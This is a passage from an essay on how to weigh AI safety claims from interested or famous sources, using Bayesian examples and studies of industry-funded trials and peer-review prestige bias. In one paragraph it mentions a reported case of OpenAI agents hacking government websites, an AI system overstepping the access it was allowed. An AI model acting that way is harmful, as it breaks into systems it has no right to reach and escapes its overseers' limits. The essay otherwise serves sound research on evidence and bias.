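The source's interest makes a difference of 42 percentage points before the check and only 12 afterwards. Arguing over motives is therefore most useful when nobody can test the claim. When a test is possible, readers will usually learn more from it than from looking into the source's finances. Even the interested company's "yes" raised belief a little. A "yes" would lower belief only if the source said it more often when the claim was false than when it was true, as a habitual liar might.

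A source that speaks against its interest is the most convincing of the three. It says "yes" only half the time when the claim is true, because it would rather keep quiet, but almost never when the claim is false. Its silence is only weak evidence against the claim. If the reader asks and the company says nothing, the reader's belief in the claim falls only from 0.20 to 0.11, since the company would often have kept quiet about a real problem.

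A statement is against interest only if the source really stands to lose by making it. Transluce, the evaluation lab where Stosz now works, revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Transluce has tested systems for OpenAI and could have lost that work by publishing the finding, so the report looks like a statement against interest. But an evaluation lab also gains attention and customers when it finds something alarming. If a reader thinks a source is equally likely to gain or lose from "yes", the chances of a "yes" average 0.70 if the claim is true and 0.31 if it is false. The ratio is then 2.3, and the reader's belief in the claim rises to 0.36. That is much closer to 0.27 than to the 0.69 that a disinterested source would justify, so being unsure which way a source's interest runs doesn't cancel the interest.

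### Strong evidence from a doubtful source

In these sums the source and the evidence are a single number. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to separate them. They give the source some probability of being reliable, and work out how likely its report would be in each case:

P(report if true) = P(report if true and source reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report if true and source unreliable) × P(unreliable)

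The same calculation for a false claim gives the other term in the likelihood ratio. The source's reliability therefore multiplies the effect of the evidence, so the same doubt about a source weakens the evidence more in some cases than in others.

Discounting a source limits how far its claims can raise a reader's belief. Suppose a company is reliable with probability 0.6 and otherwise says "yes" or "no" at random. Even if the evidence it describes would be conclusive coming from a perfect source, the company says "yes" with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false. Its "yes" is therefore at most four times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who starts at 0.20 can't go above 0.50. The same limit applies when a company publishes a longer and more detailed safety case for its own model, if readers can't verify the details. Only another source, or access to the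 underlying records, can raise belief further.

Hahn and colleagues then tested whether people reason roughly in this way. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which one speaker argued, for example, that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced the other speaker should be. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the ratings, and the combination of fifty experiments and *Science* was rated higher than the sum of the two effects would predict.

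In the other experiment, 120 students at Cardiff University rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink works, before and after reading a text about it. The text came from either a consumer watchdog or the circular email. When it relied on testimonials, it changed students' beliefs significantly more if it came from the watchdog. The source made no significant difference when the text was silly, or when it was full of figures and mentioned independent tests. Hahn and colleagues regard this as compatible with their theory, in which the effect of the source can grow or shrink with the strength of the evidence. This was a weak test of the theory, because each group had only 20 students and the theory allows either pattern. The result for the figures is also a little worrying, because whoever wrote the email could have made them up. Readers of a company's technical report may likewise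 treat precise numbers as a sign of reliability, even though the numbers depend on the company's honesty as much as the rest of the report does.

How much to discount a source depends on the reader's estimate of its reliability, which may be wrong. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how a low opinion of a source can lead a reader to dismiss sound evidence, and so lose the chance to correct that opinion. It suggests a second level of learning, in which the reader also tests their opinion of the source as a hypothesis. Relevant evidence includes whether the source has been consistent, whether its predictions came true and whether other sources agree with it. For example, someone who has discounted Anthropic's warnings since 2025 could check which of them have proved accurate.

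### Independence and double counting

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. In the example, the result of the check must depend on whether the model can break into the network, and not on what the company has already said. Suppose the checker accepts the company's answer half the time and does real work the other half. A successful check would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.7 instead of 16, and belief in the interested company's claim would end at 0.39 instead of 0.86.

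This is why Stosz's complaint about companies choosing their own evaluators is serious. An evaluator who hopes for another contract, or who works from data the company selected, may partly repeat the company's result. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. It also objects that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties are reasons to use a ratio smaller than 16, though they don't show that either evaluator has skewed a result. How much smaller the ratio should be depends on what data the evaluator saw and who could stop it from publishing.

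Readers can also go wrong by counting the same fact twice. Suppose a company reports that its model resisted attempts to misuse it. A reader notices that the attempts were feeble and cuts the likelihood ratio sixfold, from 9 to 1.5. The reader then remembers that companies have an incentive to choose feeble tests, and cuts the ratio sixfold again, to 0.25. Belief in the claim falls from a prior of 0.20 to 0.06, so the reader has turned weak support into evidence against the claim. But the incentive mattered only because it made feeble tests likely, and the reader had already seen that the tests were feeble. The incentive should lower the ratio again only to account for what the paper leaves out.

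Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had this dispute over its checklist for rating bias in clinical trials. Some people wanted to add the source of funding as a standard item. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) replied that drug companies' trials are mostly competent, and that the problem is unreported trials, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of what to compare a drug with. If a company hides its failed trials, the published ones may be sound, but a reviewer who combines only those will get a biased result. Sterne wanted every review to state who paid for the trials. When a company had paid, he wanted reviewers to search harder for missing evidence, but not to dismiss the evidence they found.

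### Do interested sources report skewed results?

So far, we have only assumed that interested sources say "yes" too readily. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

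Company-sponsored studies found the sponsor's product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Favourable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as common in sponsored studies (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for harms was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and its interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show a difference in either direction. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

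These figures support a smaller discount than the worked example did. There, the interested source said "yes" about 2.5 times as often as the disinterested one, counting true and false claims together. If it said "yes" only 1.27 times as often, and the excess came entirely from false claims, it would say "yes" to about 19% of false claims. Its likelihood ratio would be 4.8, and belief would reach 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the disinterested source. The drug industry's record therefore doesn't justify ignoring AI companies altogether. But AI companies don't have to register their tests as drug companies do, so their skew could be larger, and nobody has measured it on a comparable scale.

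Checking each study's design wouldn't have removed the skew. Sponsored and independent studies did equally well on most items of the standard checklist, including how they assigned patients to treatments, and the sponsored ones did better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the checklist can't explain the bias. This weakens Drazen's advice to "believe the data" and gives some support to the people who wanted funding added to the checklist. But it also fits Sterne's account, since the checklist rates one study at a time and is a poor way to detect missing studies or comparisons chosen to favor the sponsor.

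In sponsored studies, the results and conclusions also agreed less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Sterne's example is a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, published in 2000 and funded by the drug's manufacturer, Merck. Patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on an older drug, naproxen. The trial's authors, who all worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, suggested that naproxen protects the heart. By the time Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, an estimated 80 million people had taken it. The numbers that revealed the danger had been in print for four years. Readers who discounted the explanation but kept the numbers would have seen the danger, while rejecting the whole paper because of its funding would have meant losing the best evidence against the drug.

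Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that psychiatric drugs looked substantially more effective in trials paid for by their own manufacturers. The study compared trials in which different sponsors had tested exactly the same pairs of drugs, so the difference wasn't simply due to companies testing better drugs. The visible features of the trials didn't account for it either, but the failure to publish some results explained an important part of it. Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

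Interested sources don't always exaggerate their results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that companies' animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed smaller benefits than other researchers' studies did. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants to know whether the drug works, while an academic wants a striking result to publish. Yet the companies' written conclusions were favourable in 18 of 19 studies, compared with 21 of 28 for the others. An AI company's internal tests may likewise be more reliable than the announcement based on them.

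Social media research is closer to AI because companies control most of the data in both fields. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, though only 20% disclosed any. After adding editors and estimating the ties of anonymous reviewers, they put the share of papers with some link to industry at about 80%.

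Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies may be steering research towards their users' behaviour and away from their products, or they may be funding scientists who already had those interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell which. They didn't measure whether papers with ties reached different findings on the same question, so their study is evidence about which questions get asked. The equivalent for AI would be a literature full of accurate tests that companies are happy to see. Discounting each paper wouldn't make up for the missing research.

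*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier article by some of the same researchers, describes how findings can be biased without fraud. It compares the statistical standards used in different studies of Facebook. Meta's researchers accepted a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 American election, which Meta ran with academics, used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. In one of them, staying off the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, a result that was significant at the usual threshold before the correction but not after it. Each choice is defensible on its own, so a reader who saw only one of the studies would have no reason to object.

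Readers can discount a source only for ties they know about. Trials of funding disclosure, like the one that prompted Drazen's editorial, tell readers about these ties, but published papers often don't. Of the 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. The true share is probably higher, because when the team compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

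## The view that undue trust in prestigious sources is the larger problem

According to a third view, technical reviewers go wrong more by trusting famous names too readily than by doubting interested sources. If that is right, they are too easy on claims from large AI labs and too hard on claims from unknown authors. A reader who has learned to discount interested sources can still trust the wrong people, because the companies with the most to gain from AI safety claims also employ some of the best-known researchers in the field.

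The sociologist Robert Merton named the pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. He argued that eminent scientists get "disproportionately great credit" while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. But he thought that fame had some basis. Eminent scientists often have a self-assurance, gained partly from working in creative places, that encourages them to take on risky but important problems, and they then attract money and talent.

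A famous source may do better work, so a reader who trusts it more isn't necessarily making a mistake. To find out whether the trust is excessive, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only the name attached to it.

### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's prominence affects peer review, using a real submission to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, and Inoua had 42. The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, showing some only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Nobody had posted the paper online or presented it, so reviewers couldn't look up who had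 written it.

The main analysis uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation had not named an author, which means that the name could not have influenced who agreed to review. Their recommendations were:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the paper. Those who saw Smith's name gave higher ratings on all six, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Those who saw Inoua's name gave lower ratings on three of the six than reviewers who saw no name, including on whether the data supported the conclusions. An author's record can't change what is in the figures, so this is source bias even if a Nobel laureate deserves extra trust in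 general.

Huber and colleagues attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the rater hasn't yet assessed. They doubt friendship explains it, since few reviewers are likely to have known Smith. Flattery would have been useless because the authors never learned who the reviewers were. Experience didn't protect reviewers from the effect, since those with many citations were no less affected than those with few.

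The experiment used only one paper, and most well-known authors are less famous than a Nobel laureate, so their names would probably have a smaller effect. Nobody knows which verdict the paper deserved. But Smith and Inoua wrote it together, so its quality was the same whichever name reviewers saw, and the name must have misled at least some of those who used it to judge quality.

The name also affected who was willing to review the paper. Two further groups saw a name in the invitation. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The small difference between Inoua and no name could easily be chance. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name before agreeing were milder than those who learned it later, probably because the people most inclined to dismiss an unknown author had already declined. This reduced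 his disadvantage relative to an anonymous author, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage was as large as before.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, describe two trials. In one, an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers an invented paper that listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers who finished, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable. In the other, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve papers to the prestigious psychology journals that had published them, using made-up names and institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method.

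Peters and Ceci's trial is famous but hard to interpret, because they didn't resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. Some of the papers would probably have failed a second time even under those names. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a set of papers through two separate committees, the results implied that only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers would be accepted again if the selection were repeated.

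### Famous authors and top companies at WSDM

Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two halves and hid the authors' names from one half. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half, apart from 47 that ended up with three reviews. The researchers used the scores from reviewers who couldn't see names to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers recommended some papers more often than those estimates would predict.

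Reviewers who could see who wrote a paper were more likely to recommend papers from well-known sources. The odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, defined as someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications in all. They were 1.58 times as high for a paper from one of the world's top 50 computer science universities, and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If an anonymous paper had a 30% chance of a positive recommendation, a famous author would raise it to 41%, a top university to 40% and a top company to 47%. The company figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 1.3 to 3.4.

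Reviewers who could see names gave similar average scores to those who couldn't, so seeing names didn't make them more generous overall. It did affect which papers they asked to review. When reviewers bid for papers before the conference assigned them, those who could see names bid for 22% fewer, and their bids leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. Tomkins and Heavlin both worked at Google, so they were reporting that reviewers had been too generous to papers from companies like their own.

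That conclusion may be too strong. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that the method can find bias that isn't there. Two reviewers give only a rough measure of a paper's quality. At WSDM, the scores of two reviewers who read the same paper without names had a correlation of about 0.38. If papers from Google really are better on average, this rough measure will miss some of their quality. Reviewers who can see names will still notice it and recommend those papers more often, and the analysis will attribute the difference to the name. In simulations without any bias, the method falsely detected bias at least 50% of the time under some conditions, when the rate should have been 5%.

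Stelmakh and colleagues claim that the test can't guarantee that the WSDM reviewers were biased, not that the reviewers were unbiased. The finance experiment doesn't have this problem, because every reviewer read the same paper. It is therefore better evidence that names can change verdicts, but the WSDM study covers hundreds of papers and some large companies.

### Preprints at a machine learning conference

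Most large AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post preprints before the review begins, so a reviewer may come across a paper with its authors' names on it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes all its reviews and decisions, including those for rejected papers, so researchers can compare papers that were posted as preprints before review with papers that were not.

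Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, made this comparison for ICLR 2026, which reviewed more than 18,000 papers. They graded the authors' institutions on a ten-step prestige scale, using a world ranking for universities and a language model for companies, with labs such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI on the top step. Reviewers' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose with prestige whether or not the authors were identifiable, but a little faster when they were. Over the whole prestige scale, the extra rise was between 0.06 and 0.19 points, depending on whether the analysis used the first author's institution, the most prestigious one or the average. It was not statistically significant for the first author.

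Even the largest of these figures is small compared with the advantage prestigious authors had under anonymous review. By the average measure, their papers scored about 0.45 points higher than those at the bottom of the scale. Unless reviewers often guessed who the authors were, most of this advantage comes from the papers themselves, and perfect anonymity would not remove it.

Still, a small shift in ratings can decide a borderline case. Among papers with identifiable authors, one step up the prestige scale raised the chance of reaching a rating of 4.5, close to the level needed for acceptance, by 2.5 percentage points. It raised the chance of reaching 2 or 7 by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between the two groups as an upper bound on the effect of reputation, because authors who post preprints early tend to come from more prestigious institutions. However,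 a simulation with AI models as reviewers found an effect in the same direction.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examines close decisions at ICLR, where a senior reviewer called an area chair decides whether to accept a paper when the reviewers' scores don't settle the matter. Of 31,711 submissions between 2019 and 2025, 10,416 had scores near the point where a paper has an even chance of acceptance. Among papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 computer science institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower in one part of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other. The study found no reliable gap in the scores themselves, so the disparity seems to arise when the area chair decides.

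The gap also depends almost entirely on whether a preprint had made the authors identifiable. When a preprint had done so, papers from outside the top 25 were 3.4 points less likely to be accepted than others with the same scores. Otherwise, the gap was 0.2 points. This would be expected if names influenced area chairs, since quality that a chair notices in an anonymous manuscript should count equally with or without a preprint.

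There are reasons for caution about these figures. When Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels among the papers at random, gaps as large as the real one appeared in about a quarter of the shuffles, so the 2019–2025 result could be chance. They then ran the same analysis on ICLR 2026, which they had not looked at when they registered their plan, and found a gap of 2.8 points. Shuffling produced one that large only about 3% of the time. But the comparison between identifiable and unidentifiable papers was not one of their main planned tests. Authors choose whether to post preprints, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and nobody knows whether the area chairs saw the preprints.

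The advantage also didn't rise steadily with prestige. Compared with papers from outside the top 25, those from institutions ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 points, but those from the top 10 had an advantage of only 0.5. If area chairs simply favored famous institutions, the top 10 should have gained the most.

### Testing for a higher bar

A gap in acceptance at equal scores doesn't prove that area chairs are unfair, because they also read the paper, the written reviews and the authors' replies. They may notice strengths that the scores miss, and papers from top institutions may have more of them. Economists have long had the same difficulty with bank loans, and Gary Becker suggested looking at what happens after the decision, which is called an outcome test. If a bank demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black applicants who do get loans should repay more often,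 because the bank approved only exceptionally reliable ones. Similarly, if unknown authors face a higher bar in peer review, their accepted papers should do better later on.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give an example in which the outcome test gives the wrong answer. A bank lends to everyone in two groups who has at least a 50% chance of repaying. One group has more applicants who are almost sure to repay, so 71% of its borrowers repay, compared with 64% of the other group's. The outcome test would indicate that the bank had held the first group to a higher standard, though the bank applied the same rule to both.

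Their solution is to conclude that a group faces a higher bar only if its members are accepted less often and those accepted also do better. For unknown authors, that means:

P(accepted | unknown) < P(accepted | prestigious)

P(success | accepted, unknown) > P(success | accepted, prestigious)

A false alarm would require unknown authors to have a smaller share of their papers accepted, and their accepted papers to be stronger, even though everyone faces the same bar. If unknown authors submit weaker papers on average, the ones that clear a common bar will also be weaker. If they submit stronger papers, a larger share will clear the bar. The argument assumes that the stronger a paper looks, the more likely it is to come from one particular group. This is roughly true when decision-makers find both groups equally hard to judge, but it could fail if area chairs found the work of familiar labs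 much easier to judge.

Ibrahim and colleagues adapted this test to ICLR. They measured later success by citations, two kinds of novelty and how far a paper displaced the work before it. ICLR also publishes its rejected submissions, so for those they added the standing of the venue that eventually published them. If area chairs had been turning away good work by unknown authors, those papers should have done well elsewhere. They ran 27 tests covering institutions, countries and gender, and none supported a higher bar for groups thought to be disadvantaged. Among both accepted and rejected borderline papers, those from outside the top 25 institutions later received fewer citations than those from the top 25 with the same scores.

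This doesn't show that the area chairs were unbiased. The test is built to avoid false accusations, so it can miss real bias. The evidence about rejected papers is also incomplete, since the team could trace only about 70% of them to a later publication. Citations may also be subject to the Matthew effect. If researchers cite a paper partly because of who wrote it, papers from top institutions will look more successful than they deserve, which could hide a higher bar for papers from other institutions. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how often the authors had been cited before, but that may not remove the whole effect.

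The test would also miss an area chair who uses the author's institution as an accurate guide to quality, which economists call statistical discrimination. Suppose that, among papers with a certain borderline score, 55% of those from top institutions are good and 45% of the others are. An area chair who knows this, and who wants every accepted paper to have at least an even chance of being good, will accept the papers from top institutions and reject the rest, unless something else in a paper changes the estimate. Because the bar is 50% for everyone, the papers that only just clear it are good half the time in both groups, and the test shows no difference between them.

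An area chair who held outsiders to a higher standard might require a 50% chance that a paper is good if it comes from a top institution, and 60% if it comes from anywhere else. The outsiders' papers that barely got in would then be good 60% of the time, and the test could detect the difference. The same would happen if the area chair overestimated how much an institution reveals about a paper's quality, because underrating outsiders' papers has the same effect as requiring more of them.

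An accurate prejudgement gives the institution no more weight than it deserves, so in that respect it isn't source bias. It still defeats the purpose of double-blind review, which is to have each paper judged on its own. In the example, 45% of the papers that the area chair turned down were good, and they were rejected because of how other people's papers had fared. Each rejection also leaves an unknown author with one publication fewer to build a reputation on, which helps to keep them unknown.

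### Evidence that prestige helps little, or even hurts

In economics, referees may hold successful authors to a higher standard. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals. Among papers that referees had rated alike, those by authors with eight recent publications in major journals received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. Editors corrected for only a small part of this difference. If citations measure quality, as the outcome test assumes, the referees were asking more of the prolific authors.

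The other possibility is that prolific authors get more citations than their papers deserve. To check, Card and DellaVigna showed economists pairs of published papers, one by prolific authors and one by less prolific ones, along with their citation counts, and asked what the relative counts should have been. On average, the economists would have reduced the prolific authors' relative citations by only 2%, with a standard error of 5%. This is only modestly reassuring, since the same names, or the citation counts, may have influenced the economists.

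These findings are compatible with those of the finance experiment. Referees may rate a paper more highly because of a famous name and still underestimate how often other people will cite it. Measured against citations, they would then seem to hold famous authors to a higher bar, even though the name had helped. But the economics data count against the idea that prestige is a large unearned advantage everywhere. So does an older experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, which Tomkins and colleagues also describe. The *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be reviewed with or without authors' names. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way, while those at middling universities did better when reviewers could see their names.

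Other results are similarly mixed. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) matched 1,486 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022 that were posted early as preprints with similar papers that were not. In most of their analyses, posting early changed the chance of acceptance by less than 4%, and the effect did not differ significantly with the authors' citations or the rank of their institutions. This may not contradict Ibrahim and colleagues. Only about 38% of the papers they considered were borderline, so a 3.4-point gap among those alone would average about 1.3 points across all papers, too small to detect reliably with 1,486 pairs.

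The ITCS conference in theoretical computer science tried revealing authors' names after reviewers had submitted their first review. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) found that reviewers then changed their overall score in only 32 of 451 reviews (7.1%), and that the changes were not significantly associated with the rank of the authors' institutions. Perhaps names mostly influence reviewers before they have formed an opinion. However, 32 changes are too few to rule out a modest effect.

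People may also be more willing to pass on a prestigious paper even when they don't think its evidence is stronger. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment in which 899 professors at American schools of public health read four abstracts, with authors from either rich or poor countries. The professors were more likely to recommend one of the four to a colleague when its authors came from a rich country, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. Their ratings of the strength of the evidence showed no such bias.

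### A safety paper from a leading lab and one from an unaffiliated author

None of this research tested papers about AI safety, so applying it to them is an inference from finance, web search and machine learning in general. The effects were small at conferences that hide names, a few percentage points at most. But safety claims often reach readers as company reports, blog posts and preprints with the names at the top. Those readers are more like the finance reviewers who saw Smith's name, so the effect on them could be larger than at ICLR.

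Suppose a leading lab publishes a test in which its new model resists misuse. The lab's interest in the result gives reviewers a reason to trust it less, but the lab's fame will tend to make them trust it more. At WSDM, papers from companies had the largest estimated advantage, so fame outweighed any suspicion of commercial motives there. But that conference dealt mostly with technical work on search and data, and few of the papers would have assured the public that a company's own product was safe. Reviewers may be more suspicious when a company's interest is so obvious.

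Reviewers could also mistake a lab's fame, which is a sign of technical skill at building capable models, for a sign that the lab is open about those models' faults. They might then treat its claims like those of a disinterested source and become far too confident in them. Some extra trust can be reasonable, since a famous lab has a reputation to lose if it misreports a result, but that risk deters misreporting only when outsiders can detect it.

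An author with no affiliation first has to get people to read their work. Reviewers in the finance and WSDM experiments favored well-known sources when choosing what to review. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a study of 71 computer science conferences, found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. The study compared different conferences, so something other than the visible names may explain the difference.

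If people do read the paper, the finance experiment suggests that some will find the same data less convincing than they would under a famous name. The ICLR results suggest that this matters mainly for middling papers, since excellent papers tend to do well and very weak ones badly whoever wrote them. Many safety papers could be in the middle, because evidence about future harm is rarely conclusive.

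Being unknown should hurt an author least when readers can check the claim themselves, for example by trying a described method of getting dangerous instructions from a publicly available model. If the author instead reports what an unnamed employee said about a lab's internal tests, readers may be right to give the report little weight, even when it is true.

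## Whether expert readers mark down claims from interested sources

Researchers have studied whether expert readers mark down claims from authors who stand to gain from them, mostly in medicine. Since the early 2000s, several teams have randomly chosen which doctors learn who paid for a study, then compared the doctors' opinions of it. Similar tests of AI safety claims are scarce, so the medical trials are the closest evidence there is.

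### Doctors reading about drug trials

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, ran the trial that prompted Drazen to write "Believe the data". They invented three drugs, called lampytinib, bondaglutaraz and provasinab, and wrote abstracts (short summaries of scientific papers) for trials that had supposedly tested them. Each trial had high, medium or low rigour, depending on such things as blinding, the number of patients and the length of follow-up. Each abstract named as funder a large drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the American government, or named no funder. That made 27 abstracts. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each of the 269 internists who took part read three abstracts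 that together covered every level of rigour and every kind of funding.

The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in the rigorous trials. But when a company had funded the trial, they rated the same trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They were half as willing to prescribe after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

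The lower rating for rigour is the hardest to defend, because an abstract that reports random assignment, blinding and a long follow-up describes the same methods whoever paid for the trial. A doctor who marks down the methods because of the funder, and then marks down the conclusion for the same reason, also counts one suspicion twice. The result worried Kesselheim's team. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) quotes their view that readers should decide whether to believe a trial mainly by its "methodologic rigor", not its funding.

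*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, the journal that published the trial, sides with the doctors. It argues that investigators make so many decisions in designing, running and reporting a trial that no abstract can list them all, and probably no eight-page article can either. This is a better reason to trust the conclusion less than to rate the methods lower, though doctors who had only an abstract had to guess at some of the methods too.

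The Incidental Economist agreed that a discount could be rational, but pointed out that a list of scandals doesn't show how much more common such problems are in company trials, or therefore how large the discount should be. The site also noted the irony that three of the Kesselheim study's nine authors had reported payments from drug companies or the industry's trade association, though it didn't think this made the study less credible. A doctor who discounted every study with company ties would have to discount this one too, and its advice to judge trials by their rigour suits drug companies.

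Other experiments with invented studies had found similar results. In Lacasse and Leo (2011), *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, clinicians read about a made-up antidepressant study and found it less credible when it came with declared conflicts of interest.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used real trials instead. They took 75 abstracts of company-funded drug trials, all with favourable conclusions, and translated them into French. They hid the drugs' names and replaced the authors' names with common British ones so that readers would not recognise the trials. Each of 354 French general practitioners then read one abstract. A third saw nothing about funding or financial ties, a third saw the name of the company that funded the trial, and the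 rest saw both the company's name and which authors had ties to it. The doctors knew they were interpreting an abstract, but not that it had other versions.

The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusion on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 when the abstract didn't mention money, 3.8 when it named the company and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' ties. Confidence was 0.4 points lower with full disclosure than with none, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. Ratings of the drug's benefit were also 0.8 points lower with full disclosure, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average), and wrote that they could not exclude a smaller one.

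In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues asked psychiatrists in the Netherlands to judge an abstract about an invented psychosis drug, "vinquerine". Half of the abstracts disclosed that a company had funded the trial and employed its second author as a consultant. Independently of that, half reported that vinquerine worked better than the standard drug, and half that it worked no better and had serious side effects. The 395 psychiatrists who finished the survey rated the abstract's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with company funding and 4.76 without. That difference is well within chance, and their ratings of the methods hardly differed either.

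The psychiatrists rated the favourable abstract 0.81 points less credible than the unfavourable one, though the methods were the same, perhaps because they knew that journals prefer favourable results. The two abstracts also reported different side effects, which may have made the unfavourable one seem more realistic. Funding from the drug's maker didn't make the psychiatrists more doubtful of the favourable result, though it should have if they had been thinking about motive.

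The psychiatrists' own circumstances mattered more to their ratings than the disclosure did. Those who had recently been visited by a drug company representative rated the abstract 0.63 points more credible than others did, and those with research experience rated it 0.6 points less credible. The study did not assign the visits at random, so these are only correlations. But a journal or conference that records authors' industry ties might also want to know about its reviewers' ties.

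### Reviewers at a working journal

The doctors in these trials were reading for an experiment, but *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested disclosure on reviewers who were assessing real journal submissions. Between June 2014 and January 2018, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 1,480 manuscripts to reviewers, and 838 people returned 3,041 reviews. For each manuscript, software emailed the authors' declarations of interest to only some of its reviewers. The journal hid the authors' names from all reviewers, so the declaration was the only information about the source that any of them received.

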